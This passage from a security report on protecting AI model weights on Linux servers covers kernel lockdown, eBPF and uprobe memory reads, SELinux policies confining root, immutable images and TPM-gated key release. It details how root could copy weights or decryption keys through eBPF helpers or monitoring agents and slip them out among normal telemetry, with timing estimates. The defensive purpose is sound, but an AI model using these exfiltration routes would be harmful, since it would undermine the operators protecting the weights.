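A host that serves valuable weights is a better candidate for confidentiality mode than the machines Garrett had in mind, because it runs a narrow set of software and integrity mode leaves /proc/kcore open. The main drawback is losing monitoring as well as debugging, since many security sensors use kprobes and eBPF programs that read kernel memory. An operator should check that these sensors still work before switching modes, because losing them could make an intruder harder to detect.

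Some developers would prefer to choose restrictions individually, which would let an operator block /proc/kcore but keep kprobes. A 2025 proposal, *[PATCH 0/2] Allow individual features to be locked down*, would have allowed this, partly to help confidential virtual machines control access to their private memory. Bouchinet and his co-maintainer, Xiu Jianfeng, rejected a revised version that August because most of the restrictions can be bypassed if used alone. In Howells's example, a ban on unsigned modules does little if root can edit the check in memory.

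### Bypasses and changes since 2025

Lockdown had no dedicated maintainer from its merge until July 2025, when Bouchinet and Xiu took over. It had "suffered as a result", according to Paul Moore (2025), in *[GIT PULL] lsm/lsm-pr-20250725*.

The ban on hibernation has drawn repeated complaints. It applies even when the saved memory goes to an encrypted disk, as a user pointed out in Debian's *Secure Boot unconditionally disables hibernation* (2025). Bouchinet (2026), in *[PATCH] PM*, rejected an option to allow hibernation because root could use an altered memory image to change the kernel. Garrett (2026) presented a design that would sign memory images with hardware-backed keys. The ban hardly affects GPU servers, which have little reason to hibernate.

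The two bypasses published in 2026 both involve privcmd, a driver that lets root in a Linux virtual machine send requests to the Xen hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. In March, Xen Project's *Linux privcmd driver can circumvent kernel lockdown* (2026) reported that root could use the driver to change page tables, which would let it modify kernel memory. In April, Xen Project's *Linux kernel double free in Xen privcmd driver* (2026) described a memory-management error with a similar effect in kernels from version 3.8 onward. Neither had a workaround, so administrators had to install the patches.

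Neither flaw affects GPU hosts that run Linux directly on the hardware, but other drivers could have similar flaws. Lockdown restricts only code that calls its check, so a driver that carries out powerful requests from root without calling it leaves a gap.

Kernel developers also don't treat such gaps consistently. Bouchinet regards root as one of the attackers lockdown must resist, while the kernel's threat model doesn't count "anything performed by the root user" on the host as a vulnerability. The team that assigns vulnerability numbers for Linux initially refused one for the March flaw. Greg Kroah-Hartman of that team apologized on the day the flaw became public. He explained that other groups had requested numbers in advance for problems that turned out not to need them. Both flaws now have numbers, but an operator who relies on lockdown can't assume that every bug that lets root into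 the kernel will get one. Installing all stable kernel updates is safer than installing only those labeled as security fixes.

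## eBPF, kprobes and other tracing tools as ways to read memory

Engineers use Linux's tracing tools to watch a running kernel or program without stopping it, and security monitors use them to detect intrusions. These tools can also copy another process's memory. They bypass the attach-type check, so Yama doesn't restrict them. Kernel lockdown restricts them only in part. Even in confidentiality mode, they can still read the memory of ordinary programs, including any decrypted weights there.

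### What the tools do and who can use them

A kprobe runs extra code whenever the kernel reaches a chosen instruction, usually the start of a function. The kernel places a breakpoint there, runs the extra code when a CPU hits it, and then continues with the original instruction. The extra code can record the function's arguments and small pieces of the memory they point to.

A uprobe does the same in a user program. An engineer picks a location in a program or library file, and the kernel inserts the breakpoint into every process that runs that file. Tools can set up kprobes and uprobes through tracefs, which only root can use by default, or through perf, which requires CAP_PERFMON to create them.

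Perf counts hardware events such as cache misses, or interrupts each CPU at regular intervals to record what it is running. Most of this data reveals little about memory contents, but a sample can include up to 64 KB of a program's stack, where functions keep their temporary data. By default, ordinary users can profile their own processes, but profiling the whole host requires CAP_PERFMON.

eBPF lets a process load a small program into the kernel. A part of the kernel called the verifier first checks that the program will finish and that it accesses memory only in permitted ways. The kernel then runs it at chosen events, such as a kprobe, a uprobe, a system call or the arrival of a network packet. The program passes its results to an agent outside the kernel through shared data structures called maps. To read memory at an arbitrary address, it calls one of the kernel's helper functions.

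Loading most eBPF programs requires CAP_BPF, and tracing programs also need CAP_PERFMON. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers both. The verifier protects the kernel from faulty programs, but it doesn't limit whose data a correct tracing program may read.

### How a monitoring agent can see another process's memory

Suppose a security agent on a serving host runs under its own account and has CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON. Those capabilities don't let it open the serving process's memory file, but they do let it load an eBPF program that runs whenever the serving process makes a system call. The CPU is still using the serving process's page tables then, so the program can call a helper function to copy data from that process's memory and pass it to the agent.

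Legitimate tools read memory this way. Security monitors read the file names and commands that programs pass to the kernel. Profilers need parts of a program's stack to work out which function called which, and a Linux kernel commit message gives this use as the reason for adding another helper. Some network monitors put uprobes on encryption libraries to record traffic in plaintext. On an AI host, such a monitor could accidentally log the weight key from the key management service's reply, unless the service had encrypted the key separately.

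A helper added in Linux 5.18 copies memory from whichever process the eBPF program specifies, according to eBPF Docs' *Helper function bpf_copy_from_user_task*. The target doesn't have to be running at the time. The helper makes no ptrace attach check, so neither Yama level 3 nor a cleared dumpable flag stops it.

These helpers can't read the memory of a plug-in GPU. However, unless the GPU decrypts the weights itself, a uprobe on the function that sends them to the GPU runs while the plaintext is still in a CPU buffer. Having the loader overwrite each buffer after the transfer therefore reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it.

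### Which helpers confidentiality mode disables

In current kernel source, lockdown treats helpers that read the kernel's memory differently from those that read a program's memory. All the helpers in the table also require CAP_BPF.

| Helper | What it accesses | Further capability | Integrity mode | Confidentiality mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bpf_probe_read_kernel | Kernel memory | CAP_PERFMON | Allowed | Disabled |
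| bpf_probe_read (older) | Kernel or program memory, depending on the address | CAP_PERFMON | Allowed | Disabled |
| bpf_probe_read_user | Memory of the process running at the time | CAP_PERFMON | Allowed | Allowed |
| bpf_copy_from_user | The same, and can wait for missing pages | CAP_PERFMON | Allowed | Allowed |
| bpf_copy_from_user_task | Memory of any chosen process | CAP_PERFMON | Allowed | Allowed |
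| bpf_probe_write_user | Writes to the memory of the process running at the time | CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Disabled | Disabled |

Lockdown doesn't protect weights in a program's memory from tracing, even with Yama at level 3. Its confidentiality mode is still useful because it blocks the kernel-read helpers, which could otherwise read the same keys and weights as /proc/kcore.

The gap is partly a historical accident. Howells (2019) proposed the restriction on eBPF to protect keys, such as the one that signs hibernation images. At first, a single helper read both kernel memory and a program's memory, and confidentiality mode disabled it. Developers later split the helper because, according to the commit message *bpf*, the same address can refer to both on some processors. Only the kernel version kept the lockdown check. *eBPF lockdown* (2020), a slide deck from the Linux Plumbers Conference, already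 questioned whether the mode left out the version that reads program memory.

In 2017, a reviewer in the mailing-list thread *bpf* objected to the whole approach, arguing that if root isn't trusted, the only way to stop eBPF from reading memory is to disable it completely.

Unlike kprobes, uprobes remain available in confidentiality mode, because lockdown does not restrict them and tools can set them up through perf. The check on helpers also does not cover every read of kernel memory, because tracing programs can follow typed pointers through the kernel's data structures without calling a helper.

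The kernel checks lockdown when it loads an eBPF program, not each time the program calls a helper. A program that an agent loaded before confidentiality mode was enabled can therefore keep reading kernel memory. Operators should set the mode at boot, before any agent starts.

Writing is more restricted than reading. Borkmann, in *bpf*, describes a restriction on writes to program memory that applies even in integrity mode. It disables an eBPF helper that Borkmann compared to ptrace, which can also change another process's memory. But recent kernels let an eBPF program on a uprobe change the traced program's registers, which the restriction doesn't cover. An attacker might use this to make a serving process copy weights back from the GPU.

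### How much of a model an attacker could extract

The time needed to copy the weights offers little protection if the serving process has all of them in CPU memory. As a rough estimate, an eBPF program that copied 4 KB at a time, 25,000 times a second, would read about 100 MB per second and copy a 1 TB model in a little under three hours. At ten times that rate, copying would take about 16 minutes, and sending the data out could be the slower step.

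If the weights stay only on the GPU after loading, the attacker has to copy them while they load. A host that loads 1 TB at 10 GB per second finishes in 100 seconds. A uprobe makes the program wait while the eBPF code runs, so copying everything at 1 GB per second would stretch the load to more than a quarter of an hour, which an operator would probably notice. A patient attacker could instead copy a small part of the weights at each restart, on many hosts.

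Training hosts are easier targets for bulk copying because they hold checkpoint copies in CPU memory. Perf's stack samples are a poor way to steal weights on any host, because programs rarely keep large arrays on the stack.

A key is far easier to take, because a 32-byte key fits in one read at one event and the delay is too short to notice. Monitoring agents also routinely send data off the host, so a stolen key could leave through an approved connection, hidden among ordinary records.

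The best protection is to keep the key away from tracing tools. An operator can fetch the key, unlock the weights and erase every copy of the key outside the kernel before any agent starts. This works well at boot but less well later, because a serving program that decrypts its own weights needs the key again whenever it restarts.

### What a GPU node loses without tracing

An operator can build a kernel without the system call that loads eBPF programs, but a typical GPU node needs it. Many container network plugins use eBPF to route traffic and enforce network rules. Security monitors such as Falco and Tetragon use it to detect suspicious activity, and some GPU profilers use uprobes to time calls to CUDA. On hosts with version 2 of Linux's control groups, container software also uses eBPF to control which devices, including GPUs, a container may open, so removing eBPF would remove one of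 the controls on GPU access.

Blocking only tracing programs is less disruptive, but it still disables many monitors and profilers. The operator has to choose between preventing agents from reading the host's memory and being able to detect an intruder.

If the agents stay, the operator is trusting them with the weights, along with anyone who can change their software or configuration. That may include an outside vendor that pushes automatic updates. An agent with a small, fixed set of eBPF programs is safer than one that accepts new programs from a central server. Before deploying an agent, an operator can check which helpers its programs call. A program that calls none of the read helpers has much less access to memory.

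### Disabling unprivileged eBPF and splitting capabilities

Since version 5.16, mainline Linux has by default stopped processes without the relevant capabilities from loading eBPF programs. Setting unprivileged_bpf_disabled to 1 locks this restriction in place until a reboot, while the default value of 2 lets root turn unprivileged eBPF back on. The restriction keeps ordinary users from exploiting bugs in the verifier, some of which have given attackers kernel-level access. It doesn't change who can read memory through eBPF's read helpers, because unprivileged programs never had access to them.

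Linux 5.8 separated CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON from CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Of the two, CAP_PERFMON matters for reading memory. A network plugin with only CAP_BPF and CAP_NET_ADMIN can't use any of the helpers in the table. Some plugins request CAP_PERFMON anyway because the verifier applies stricter rules to programs without it.

The split achieves less for tracing agents. An agent that gives up CAP_SYS_ADMIN but keeps the two narrower capabilities loses the write helper and many unrelated powers, yet can still read every process's memory. The split also does not restrict an attacker with root, who normally has all the capabilities.

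BPF tokens, added in Linux 6.9, let an administrator give a container access to eBPF without giving it privileges over the whole host. Each token lists the operations and program types it permits. Without a token, a container in its own user namespace can't load tracing programs. A token that permits tracing programs doesn't limit whose memory they can read, so a compromised container could use them to read the memory of a serving process outside the container. On a node that holds weights, tokens should permit only other program types, such as network programs.

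### Security hooks and signed programs

Only a security module can prevent root from loading eBPF programs on a kernel that supports them. Linux has no simple switch for eBPF like modules_disabled, the one for kernel modules. The kernel calls the active security modules at each eBPF load, and any of them can block it. For example, SELinux can limit loading to particular processes. An operator can also write the policy as an eBPF program, but root could then remove it unless the policy blocks its own removal.

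Signatures would let a security module accept approved programs and reject the rest. Signing an eBPF program is harder than signing a kernel module because the eBPF program's bytes change between build and load. Borkmann (2026), in *Documentation/bpf*, explains that the loading software inserts numbers assigned on the host and adjusts the program to the running kernel's data layout. The developers solve this by signing a small loader program, whose bytes stay the same, and using it to prepare and load the real programs.

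Linux 6.18 shipped the first version. The kernel verified the signature on the loader's instructions, and the loader checked the programs before installing them. Some security developers objected that the kernel never verified those programs directly. LWN, a Linux news site, reported in October 2025 that Blaise Boscaccy had posted several alternatives, none of which had been merged. In May 2026, *Reintroduce Hornet LSM* (Boscaccy, 2026) again proposed a separate security module to provide stronger guarantees.

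Linus Torvalds refused to merge Hornet. In *-next status as at v7.1-rc6* (Torvalds, 2026), he said he wasn't competent to choose between the two verification schemes and had to rely on the maintainers. Three eBPF maintainers had objected, and he had not seen Hornet's supporters try the alternatives those maintainers suggested.

The eBPF developers then addressed the main complaint by changing their own signing scheme so that the kernel verifies one signature over both the loader and its contents before the loader runs. In the discussion of *Verify BPF signed loader at load time*, Paul Moore, who maintains the framework for security modules, called this a significant improvement. Maintainers added the change to their development tree on July 8, according to an automated notice from patchwork-bot+netdevbpf (2026). Hosts on Linux 6.18 have the older scheme unless their vendor has backported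 the change. Oracle has published a trial of signing on a 6.18 kernel for its own distribution.

None of this restricts root by default. Borkmann notes that the kernel still loads unsigned programs unless a security module forbids them, and that none of the policy modules built into Linux could enforce signatures when he wrote. As with kernel modules, a signature doesn't make a program safe. If a signed monitoring tool lets its user choose which memory to read, an attacker with root can use it unmodified.

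A security policy also has to specify which keyrings it accepts, because the process that loads a program can name a keyring that it filled itself. Otherwise, root could sign a malicious program with a new key and pass the check. *AI Trajectory* (2026), a log from the automated kernel-testing system syzbot, reproduces a patch that was under review in August 2026. The patch would add a keyring used only for eBPF, which administrators would fill early in boot and then close to new keys. With the corresponding boot option on, the kernel would refuse any keyring that the loading process supplied. Unsigned programs would still load, so the host would need a security module to reject them.

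## Mandatory access control policies that confine root

Mandatory access control is a system-wide policy that the kernel applies to root as well as ordinary users. With it, an operator can give administrators a root login that can restart services and read logs but can't open the weight files or trace the serving process. The policy protects the weights only while root can't change the policy, run code inside a trusted program or compromise the kernel.

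### How the kernel consults a security module

When a process opens a file, the kernel first checks whether the file's owner, group and mode allow it, or whether the process has a capability that overrides them. If not, the kernel denies the request. Otherwise it calls a hook, a point in its code where any active security module can still refuse. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance in the kernel documentation, explains that the kernel keeps a list of modules for each hook and calls them in a configured order. Linux also has hooks for tracing processes, loading kernel modules and many other actions.

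Capability checks also go through a hook. When root tries to use CAP_SYS_PTRACE, the kernel checks that the process holds it, then calls the other modules to check whether the process may use it. A module can therefore deny root a capability that it nominally has.

The framework can't remove a module's hooks once the module registers them. Root therefore can't unload SELinux, so an attacker has to change its policy or mode instead.

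### How SELinux judges a root process by its label

SELinux, which the US National Security Agency presented to kernel developers in 2001, labels every process and resource, according to Red Hat's *Using SELinux*. A process's label is also called its domain. Rules apply to labels rather than to users or programs. In an example from Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux/Type enforcement*, processes labeled user_t can execute regular files labeled bin_t. SELinux denies anything the policy doesn't specifically allow, according to SUSE's documentation.

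SELinux rules don't refer to root's user ID, so a root process gets only the access its label allows. Packt's *SELinux System Administration* shows a root shell that can't read the password hash file or change the file's permissions.

A process normally inherits its parent's label, but it gets a different one when it runs a program that the policy designates as an entry point to another domain. In an example from Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts*, users can't edit the password file, but they can run passwd, which enters a domain that can. On an inference host, the model server enters its domain the same way when the service manager starts it. Root can't acquire the server's label by switching to the server's user account.

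### What other mechanisms can deny to root

| Mechanism | How it applies | What it can deny to root | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELinux | Labels on all processes and objects | Files, devices, tracing, capabilities, policy changes | Processes in unconfined domains |
| AppArmor | A profile for each chosen program, with files named by path | Files, tracing, capabilities | Processes without a profile, usually including root's shell |
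| Landlock | Limits that a process places on itself and its descendants | Files, network ports, tracing outside the sandbox, capabilities | Processes outside the sandbox |
| seccomp | A filter on the system calls of a process and its descendants | Whole system calls, such as ptrace | Can't tell files apart by path |
| BPF-based policy | eBPF programs attached to the security hooks | Most actions that have a hook | Root can remove the programs unless the policy prevents it |

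AppArmor is simpler to configure than SELinux, but a profile for the model server restricts only the server. A process without a profile can still trace one that has a profile. To protect the weights from root, the operator also has to write a profile for root's login that covers everything administrators run.

A process restricted by Landlock can tighten its restrictions but never remove them (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). It can't trace anything outside its sandbox, and the newest version of Landlock can also limit which capabilities the process uses. An operator could start every root session inside such a sandbox. However, files that the process opened before it was restricted stay usable, and root may be able to ask a program outside the sandbox, such as the service manager, to act on its behalf. Landlock is more useful for the model server, which can give up access to other files and most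 network ports once it has opened what it needs.

A seccomp filter can block ptrace, but Ratiu points out that it can't check file paths, so it can't distinguish /proc/pid/mem from other files. BPF-based policies are more precise. AWS's *Secure Bottlerocket deployments on Amazon EKS with KubeArmor* shows how KubeArmor can restrict an access token to particular processes when every container in the pod could otherwise read it.

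### A policy for an inference host

Suppose an inference host has three process labels: model_server_t for the server, monitor_t for the monitoring agent and admin_t for the administrator's root login. Weight files have the label weights_t and GPU device files have gpu_device_t. In slightly simplified SELinux syntax, the central rules are:

```
allow model_server_t weights_t:file { open read map };
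allow model_server_t gpu_device_t:chr_file { open read write ioctl map };

neverallow { domain -model_server_t } weights_t:file { open read map };
neverallow { domain -model_server_t } gpu_device_t:chr_file { open read write };
neverallow domain model_server_t:process ptrace;
neverallow domain self:capability { sys_module sys_rawio };
neverallow domain security_t:security { load_policy setenforce setbool };
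```

Here "domain" stands for every process label. The allow rules give the server its access. The neverallow rules make the policy compiler reject any later version of the policy that adds a conflicting permission. They have no effect on a running host, where SELinux already refuses anything the rules don't allow. The host has to load the GPU driver early in boot, before it loads this policy, because nobody can load modules afterward.

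The rule on tracing matters as much as the rule on weight files. Smalley (2005) explained in *Proposed policy feature* that anyone allowed to trace a program can control it completely, and so indirectly gains all its permissions.

Further rules let monitor_t read system statistics and send them to a collector, and let admin_t read logs and restart named services. The monitoring agent loses some functions because NVIDIA's monitoring tools open the GPU device files. The server can report GPU statistics itself, or the operator can collect some of them through the baseboard management controller. If a server's worker processes copy memory or file descriptors from each other, the tracing rule needs an exception for that server's own label.

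The policy also can't fully protect a key in the server's environment variables. SELinux uses the same permission for reading a process's environment variables and its CPU statistics, and the agent needs the statistics. Only the kernel's ordinary checks then stop the agent from reading the key.

SELinux caches its decisions and adds little delay to a few large reads, so the policy should hardly slow the server. Most of the work is in writing the policy and correcting it when a software update requires new permissions.

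### Following a root login through the policy

An attacker who steals an administrator's credentials and logs in as root gets the label admin_t. The table covers the case where the attacker has no kernel exploit.

| What root tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Open the weight files | SELinux refuses |
| Switch to the server's user account and try again | The switch may succeed, but the label stays admin_t and SELinux refuses |
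| Change the label on the weight files | SELinux refuses if admin_t can't relabel them |
| Read the decrypted disk beneath the file system | SELinux refuses if the policy also covers disk devices |
| Attach a debugger, open /proc/pid/mem or copy a file descriptor | The tracing rule blocks all three |
| Read the server's memory with eBPF or uprobes | SELinux refuses if admin_t lacks CAP_PERFMON, CAP_SYS_ADMIN and access to the tracing files |
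| Crash the server and read the dump | SELinux refuses if admin_t can neither choose the crash handler nor read its output |
| Open the GPU device files | SELinux refuses |
| Load a kernel module or read /dev/mem | SELinux refuses, and lockdown adds a second barrier |
| Modify the server's code and restart it | SELinux refuses if admin_t can't write to any file from which the server loads code |
| Have the service manager run another program under a different label | The service manager refuses if admin_t may start only named services |
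| Switch off enforcement or load another policy | The last rule blocks both |
| Reboot with SELinux turned off | This works unless something protects the boot parameters |

The central rules alone don't cover the rows that contain a condition, and a policy author can easily miss one. The server's code is probably the hardest to protect. Python serving software loads thousands of files from many directories. An administrator who can edit any of them, or a setting that controls which ones load, can run code under the server's label after the next restart.

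### Keeping root from changing the policy

On most systems root can switch off enforcement with one command. According to *security_load_policy(3)*, a Linux manual page, nobody can disable SELinux entirely after the first policy load. Root can still load a different policy or switch to permissive mode, in which SELinux logs violations without blocking them. Moore, in *selinux*, removed the last way to disable SELinux at runtime but left the boot parameter that turns it off, so root can also disable it by setting that parameter and restarting the host.

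Fedora's policy includes a switch, secure_mode_policyload, that blocks policy loads, mode changes and changes to other switches until a reboot. It is off by default. In April 2014, Szymczak reported in *SELinux boolean* that root could turn the switch back off and then stop enforcement. Fedora released a fix the following month. Operators should test whether root can reverse such settings on their own hosts, because this flaw only showed when someone tried to turn the switch off.

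Another switch, deny_ptrace, stops tracing even by unconfined processes. According to Red Hat's *Disabling ptrace()*, the switch is off by default and doesn't cover third-party packages. In Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, it didn't cover all of Red Hat's own rules either. Malik (2017) found that a crash-reporting program could still trace every process. Root can turn deny_ptrace off unless the operator has also set secure_mode_policyload. Together, the two settings work much like Yama's level 3, except that the policy can exempt particular labels.

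### Android and Bottlerocket

Android shows that a policy can confine root on a very large number of machines. The Android Open Source Project's *Kernel Security Features* requires manufacturers to enforce SELinux for every domain and forbids them to change the standard neverallow rules. In the policy that the project publishes, only four domains on a production phone can use CAP_SYS_PTRACE, nine can use raw I/O, and two can access the kprobes controls. Running as root doesn't give a process any of these powers unless its domain is allowed them. The policy also bans every domain from loading a new policy once the first is in place.

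Phones are easier to confine than GPU servers, though, because their system software changes less often and nobody needs to log in as root to repair them. Android relaxes the policy on debug builds for its own engineers, letting four more domains trace other processes and lifting the limit on raw I/O. Smalley removed the module-loading permission from the common policy but let device makers restore it for phones that need it.

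Bottlerocket, a Linux distribution from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running containers, is closer to an AI host. Its *SECURITY FEATURES* states that SELinux is always on and restricts even root processes with full capabilities. The exception is "superpowered" containers, which administrators use for maintenance and run in a permissive domain. Bottlerocket's *restricted filesystem* also warns that a sufficiently privileged user can change a file's label.

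### Unconfined logins, permissive mode and the container runtime

Many servers run SELinux without restricting root. According to the Debian Handbook, Debian's default policy covers only a few widely exposed services and leaves user sessions unrestricted. Red Hat's standard policy likewise puts root logins in an unconfined domain, which has access to nearly every label. Under that policy, giving the weight files a new label does little to protect them from root until the operator also moves root logins to a restricted domain.

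Amazon Linux 2023 starts in permissive mode, according to AWS's *SELinux*. Operators use this mode to find out what a new policy would break, but SELinux does not protect a host that stays in it. The log is also a poor record of an intrusion, because permissive mode logs each denial only once, according to Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes*.

The container runtime, which starts containers, is harder to restrict because it has to mount file systems, set up devices and assign labels. On Bottlerocket, it can start a process either as an ordinary container or in the permissive domain, according to Bottlerocket's security guidance. Anyone who can send commands to the runtime, including through the cluster's scheduler, may therefore be able to choose a more powerful label.

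According to a Bottlerocket bug report, containerd, a common container runtime, drops the requested SELinux label when a user marks a container as privileged. Operators often run driver and monitoring containers as privileged on GPU nodes. NVIDIA's example command for running a GPU container with Podman, another container tool, also turns off SELinux separation for that container. Operators can reduce the risk by rejecting privileged containers on hosts that hold weights and building the driver into the host image.

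### Code inside the server and flaws in the kernel

An attacker who runs code inside the server does so under the server's SELinux label, so SELinux doesn't keep them from the weights. The policy can still make theft harder by limiting where the server may connect, and it can stop the attacker from moving on to other programs.

As with Yama and lockdown, a kernel-level attacker can switch the policy off in memory. Security modules also add code to the kernel, which can have flaws. In March 2026, Qualys announced nine flaws in AppArmor, some present since 2017. *CrackArmor* (Abbasi, 2026) reports more than 12.6 million enterprise Linux systems with AppArmor on by default.

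The most important flaw let an unprivileged attacker load, replace or remove AppArmor profiles. The kernel checked permission only when data was written to the control files, so any program could open them for writing. An attacker could open one and get a privileged program to write to it. Combined with other flaws, this gave the attacker root access. Ubuntu's *CrackArmor* (2026) says that an attack on an ordinary host needs this privileged program, and that Qualys's version used an account with a password. A malicious container image doesn't need the privileged program and could in theory escape to the host, though nobody had demonstrated this at the time. The affected kernels include Ubuntu's NVIDIA variants.

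Ubuntu also released updates for two of the programs involved, but AppArmor maintainer Johansen (2026) wrote in *AppArmor user's please update your kernels immediately* that only a new kernel or disabling AppArmor fully removed the route to root. Abbasi adds that even without an attacker, an upgrade or restart can unload profiles and leave services unconfined without any alert.

### Exempting signed debugging tools from lockdown

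Garrett's idea of enforcing confidentiality mode's restrictions through SELinux depended on exempting one label, which debugging tools would use. EVM, a kernel feature that verifies files' security attributes, would have kept unsigned programs from running under that label.

SELinux already had the permissions Garrett's plan needed, because Smalley's *security,lockdown,selinux* had added separate ones for lockdown's integrity and confidentiality restrictions. SELinux could add to lockdown's restrictions but not lift them, so a host following the plan would have left lockdown in integrity mode and used SELinux to impose confidentiality restrictions.

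SELinux's developers removed these permissions in 2021. Moore (2021), in *selinux*, explained that SELinux evaluated each request based on the process running when the kernel made the check, which was sometimes the wrong process. Torvalds rejected two proposed fixes.

An operator can still build a rough substitute by keeping lockdown in integrity mode and reserving /proc/kcore, the tracing files and CAP_PERFMON for one debugging label. This approach is easier to get wrong because the policy author has to find every interface that exposes kernel memory.

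### Releasing weights only to a signed program

Thistle, a security vendor, documents a design for protecting AI models on edge devices that checks a program's signature instead of its label. A program in TrustZone, a protected area of ARM processors that Linux can't read, decrypts the model. A kernel module holds the decrypted model in a buffer and lets only programs with a valid signature map it, read-only. The program that loads the encrypted file never has the plaintext, and the buffer looks like an ordinary file to the inference program.

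Thistle lists five conditions: lockdown in confidentiality mode, Yama at level 3, mandatory module signatures, Secure Boot, and dm-verity, which checks disk blocks against known hashes. It warns that without them, a privileged attacker can bypass the signature check.

Those conditions don't cover tracing. Once the signed program has mapped the buffer, root could probably read it through the eBPF helpers that read a running program's memory, since confidentiality mode leaves them enabled. A host using this design therefore also needs a policy that keeps root from loading tracing programs. On a GPU server, the plaintext would also have to pass through the GPU driver, which the signature check doesn't cover.

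## Immutable images, verified boot and release of the decryption key

Root can often disable Yama, kernel lockdown and SELinux by editing the boot settings and restarting the host. Verified boot keeps a host from starting altered software, and a key server can withhold the weights' decryption key from any host that hasn't booted an approved image. Neither protects the weights from an attacker who takes over the host after it has received the key.

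### What an immutable image removes

An ordinary Linux server has a shell, an SSH server for remote logins, a package manager, interpreters such as Python, and system files that root can edit. An immutable host has few of these or none. The operator builds the operating system as a single image that the host mounts read-only, and changes it by replacing the whole image. Administrators work through a management interface with a fixed set of operations, such as reading logs or restarting a service.

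Talos Linux, a distribution for running Kubernetes (the most common system for managing containers across many machines), removes the most software. According to its *Philosophy*, its developers kept the Linux kernel but rewrote everything above it, leaving out the shell, SSH, packages and the usual GNU utilities. Bottlerocket is similar. According to Bottlerocket, its developers compile all its code in advance, so the host needs no interpreters. AWS's *Bottlerocket* explains that updates come from a repository that follows The Update Framework, a specification meant to prevent common attacks on software repositories.

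Google's Container-Optimized OS has read-only system files, but it leaves SSH open by default, and users who log in can become root with sudo, according to Google Cloud's *Security Overview*. Administrators can change files in the configuration directory, /etc, while the host is running, but a restart discards the changes.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs AI requests that are too large for a phone on servers with a cut-down operating system derived from iOS and macOS. Apple built it to protect users' data rather than weights, but a server holds both in memory in readable form, so most of the measures would help protect either. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes nodes that have no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, and that can send out only predefined logs and metrics. A node runs only code on a list that Apple has signed, and nobody can add to the list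 while the node is running.

| System | Shell access | Debugging | Kernel and code restrictions | GPU support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talos | None | Privileged container with an image of the user's choice | Blocks forced writes through /proc/pid/mem by default | NVIDIA driver as an extension built into the image |
| Bottlerocket | None in the image, but a container that is on by default can open sessions | Optional admin container with a root shell on the host | Lockdown and SELinux | NVIDIA driver in separate GPU images |
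| Container-Optimized OS | SSH, then root through sudo | Preinstalled toolbox | Restricts ptrace and unprivileged eBPF | An installer adds NVIDIA's driver after boot |
| Private Cloud Compute | None | None | Only signed code runs, and programs can't generate new code | Apple's own chips; NVIDIA GPUs on Google Cloud since 2026 |

Sidero Labs, which develops Talos, made proc_mem.force_override=never the default setting in *Talos 1.13.0-alpha.0* (2025). Google Cloud says its own defaults disable ptrace but doesn't give the Yama level. Operators should check the level, since only level 3 restricts root.

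GPU drivers complicate the use of an immutable system. If the driver is part of the image, each driver update means building and testing a new image and restarting the host. If an installer adds the driver after boot, updates are easier, but the checks on the system image don't cover the driver, so the host has to rely on module signatures.

### How each boot stage checks the next

Secure Boot is the first check. The firmware stores a set of public keys and starts only software with a signature that one of them verifies. On many Linux systems, the signature covers the kernel but not its command line, the list of settings that can turn lockdown or SELinux on and off.

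Talos closes that gap with a unified kernel image, a single signed file that includes the command line. According to Sidero Labs, the file contains the whole operating system, and under Secure Boot it ignores any command line supplied from outside the file. Changing one kernel setting therefore requires building and signing a new image.

Other distributions keep most of the operating system on a disk partition and check it with dm-verity. This kernel feature divides the partition into blocks, usually of 4 KB, and stores a 32-byte hash of each. It packs 128 hashes into a block, hashes that block, and repeats the process until a single root hash remains. A 2 GB partition has about 524,000 data blocks, which need 4,096 blocks of hashes, then 32, then one. Together, the hash blocks take up about 16 MB.

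When the kernel reads a data block from disk, dm-verity checks the hashes on the path up to the root. An attacker who changes a block would also have to change every hash above it, so the root hash has to be somewhere the attacker can't alter, such as the signed command line. According to Bottlerocket, the host restarts if the hashes don't match. dm-verity checks blocks only when the kernel reads them from disk, so it doesn't detect exploits that alter cached files in memory.

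While these checks run, a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) records what the host boots. It stores the record in platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Software can't write a chosen value to a PCR used for boot measurements. It can only extend the current value:

PCR_new = SHA-256(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

The measurement is a hash of the next component, and ‖ means joining the two values. Each boot stage measures the next one before running it, so the hash of any altered software is in the registers before that software starts. The software can't erase the hash, because the registers reset only when the machine does.

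On Talos, PCR 7 records whether Secure Boot is on and which keys the firmware trusts. PCR 11 records the contents of the kernel image and how far the boot has progressed.

### Releasing a key to an approved host

A TPM can seal a key, encrypting it so that the chip decrypts it only when certain PCRs have the right values. Sealing to exact values is inconvenient because they change with every kernel update. *Boot chain and integrity guarantees* describes how CLIP OS, a French government project for a hardened Linux system, avoids this by relying on PCR 7, which stays the same as long as the Secure Boot settings do. Talos also uses PCR 7 by default, but combines it with a signed policy for PCR 11. Each new image comes with its expected measurements, signed by the operator, and the TPM accepts any image with a valid signature.

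Talos also lets the TPM release the disk key only at one stage of the boot, before any workloads start. It then extends PCR 11 again, so a program that runs later can't get the key from the TPM. Root may still find the key in kernel memory unless lockdown is in confidentiality mode.

Sealing works for a host's own disk. The weight key is the same for many hosts, so a central key server is more practical. It can also withdraw approval from an image without access to the hosts that run it. A typical exchange has four steps:

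1. The host asks for the key, and the server replies with a random number.
2. The host's TPM signs that number together with the current PCR values, using a signing key that never leaves the chip.
3. The server checks the signature and compares the values with its list of approved images.
4. If they match, the server encrypts the weight key so that only this host can decrypt it.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying a signed report from an earlier boot.

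NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes how to release a model's decryption key to a confidential virtual machine. The model provider supplies encrypted weights and a hardened system image, and a key-release service sends the key only after it has verified both hardware and software. NVIDIA requires every component that can access plaintext weights to be inside the verified virtual machine. This also matters on hosts without confidential computing, where the measurements should cover any monitoring agent that can read the weights.

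### Restarting the host without lockdown

Suppose an attacker has root but no kernel exploit on a serving host with Yama at level 3 and lockdown in confidentiality mode. They plan to remove lockdown from the boot settings, restart the host, wait for it to fetch the weight key, and then load a malicious kernel module.

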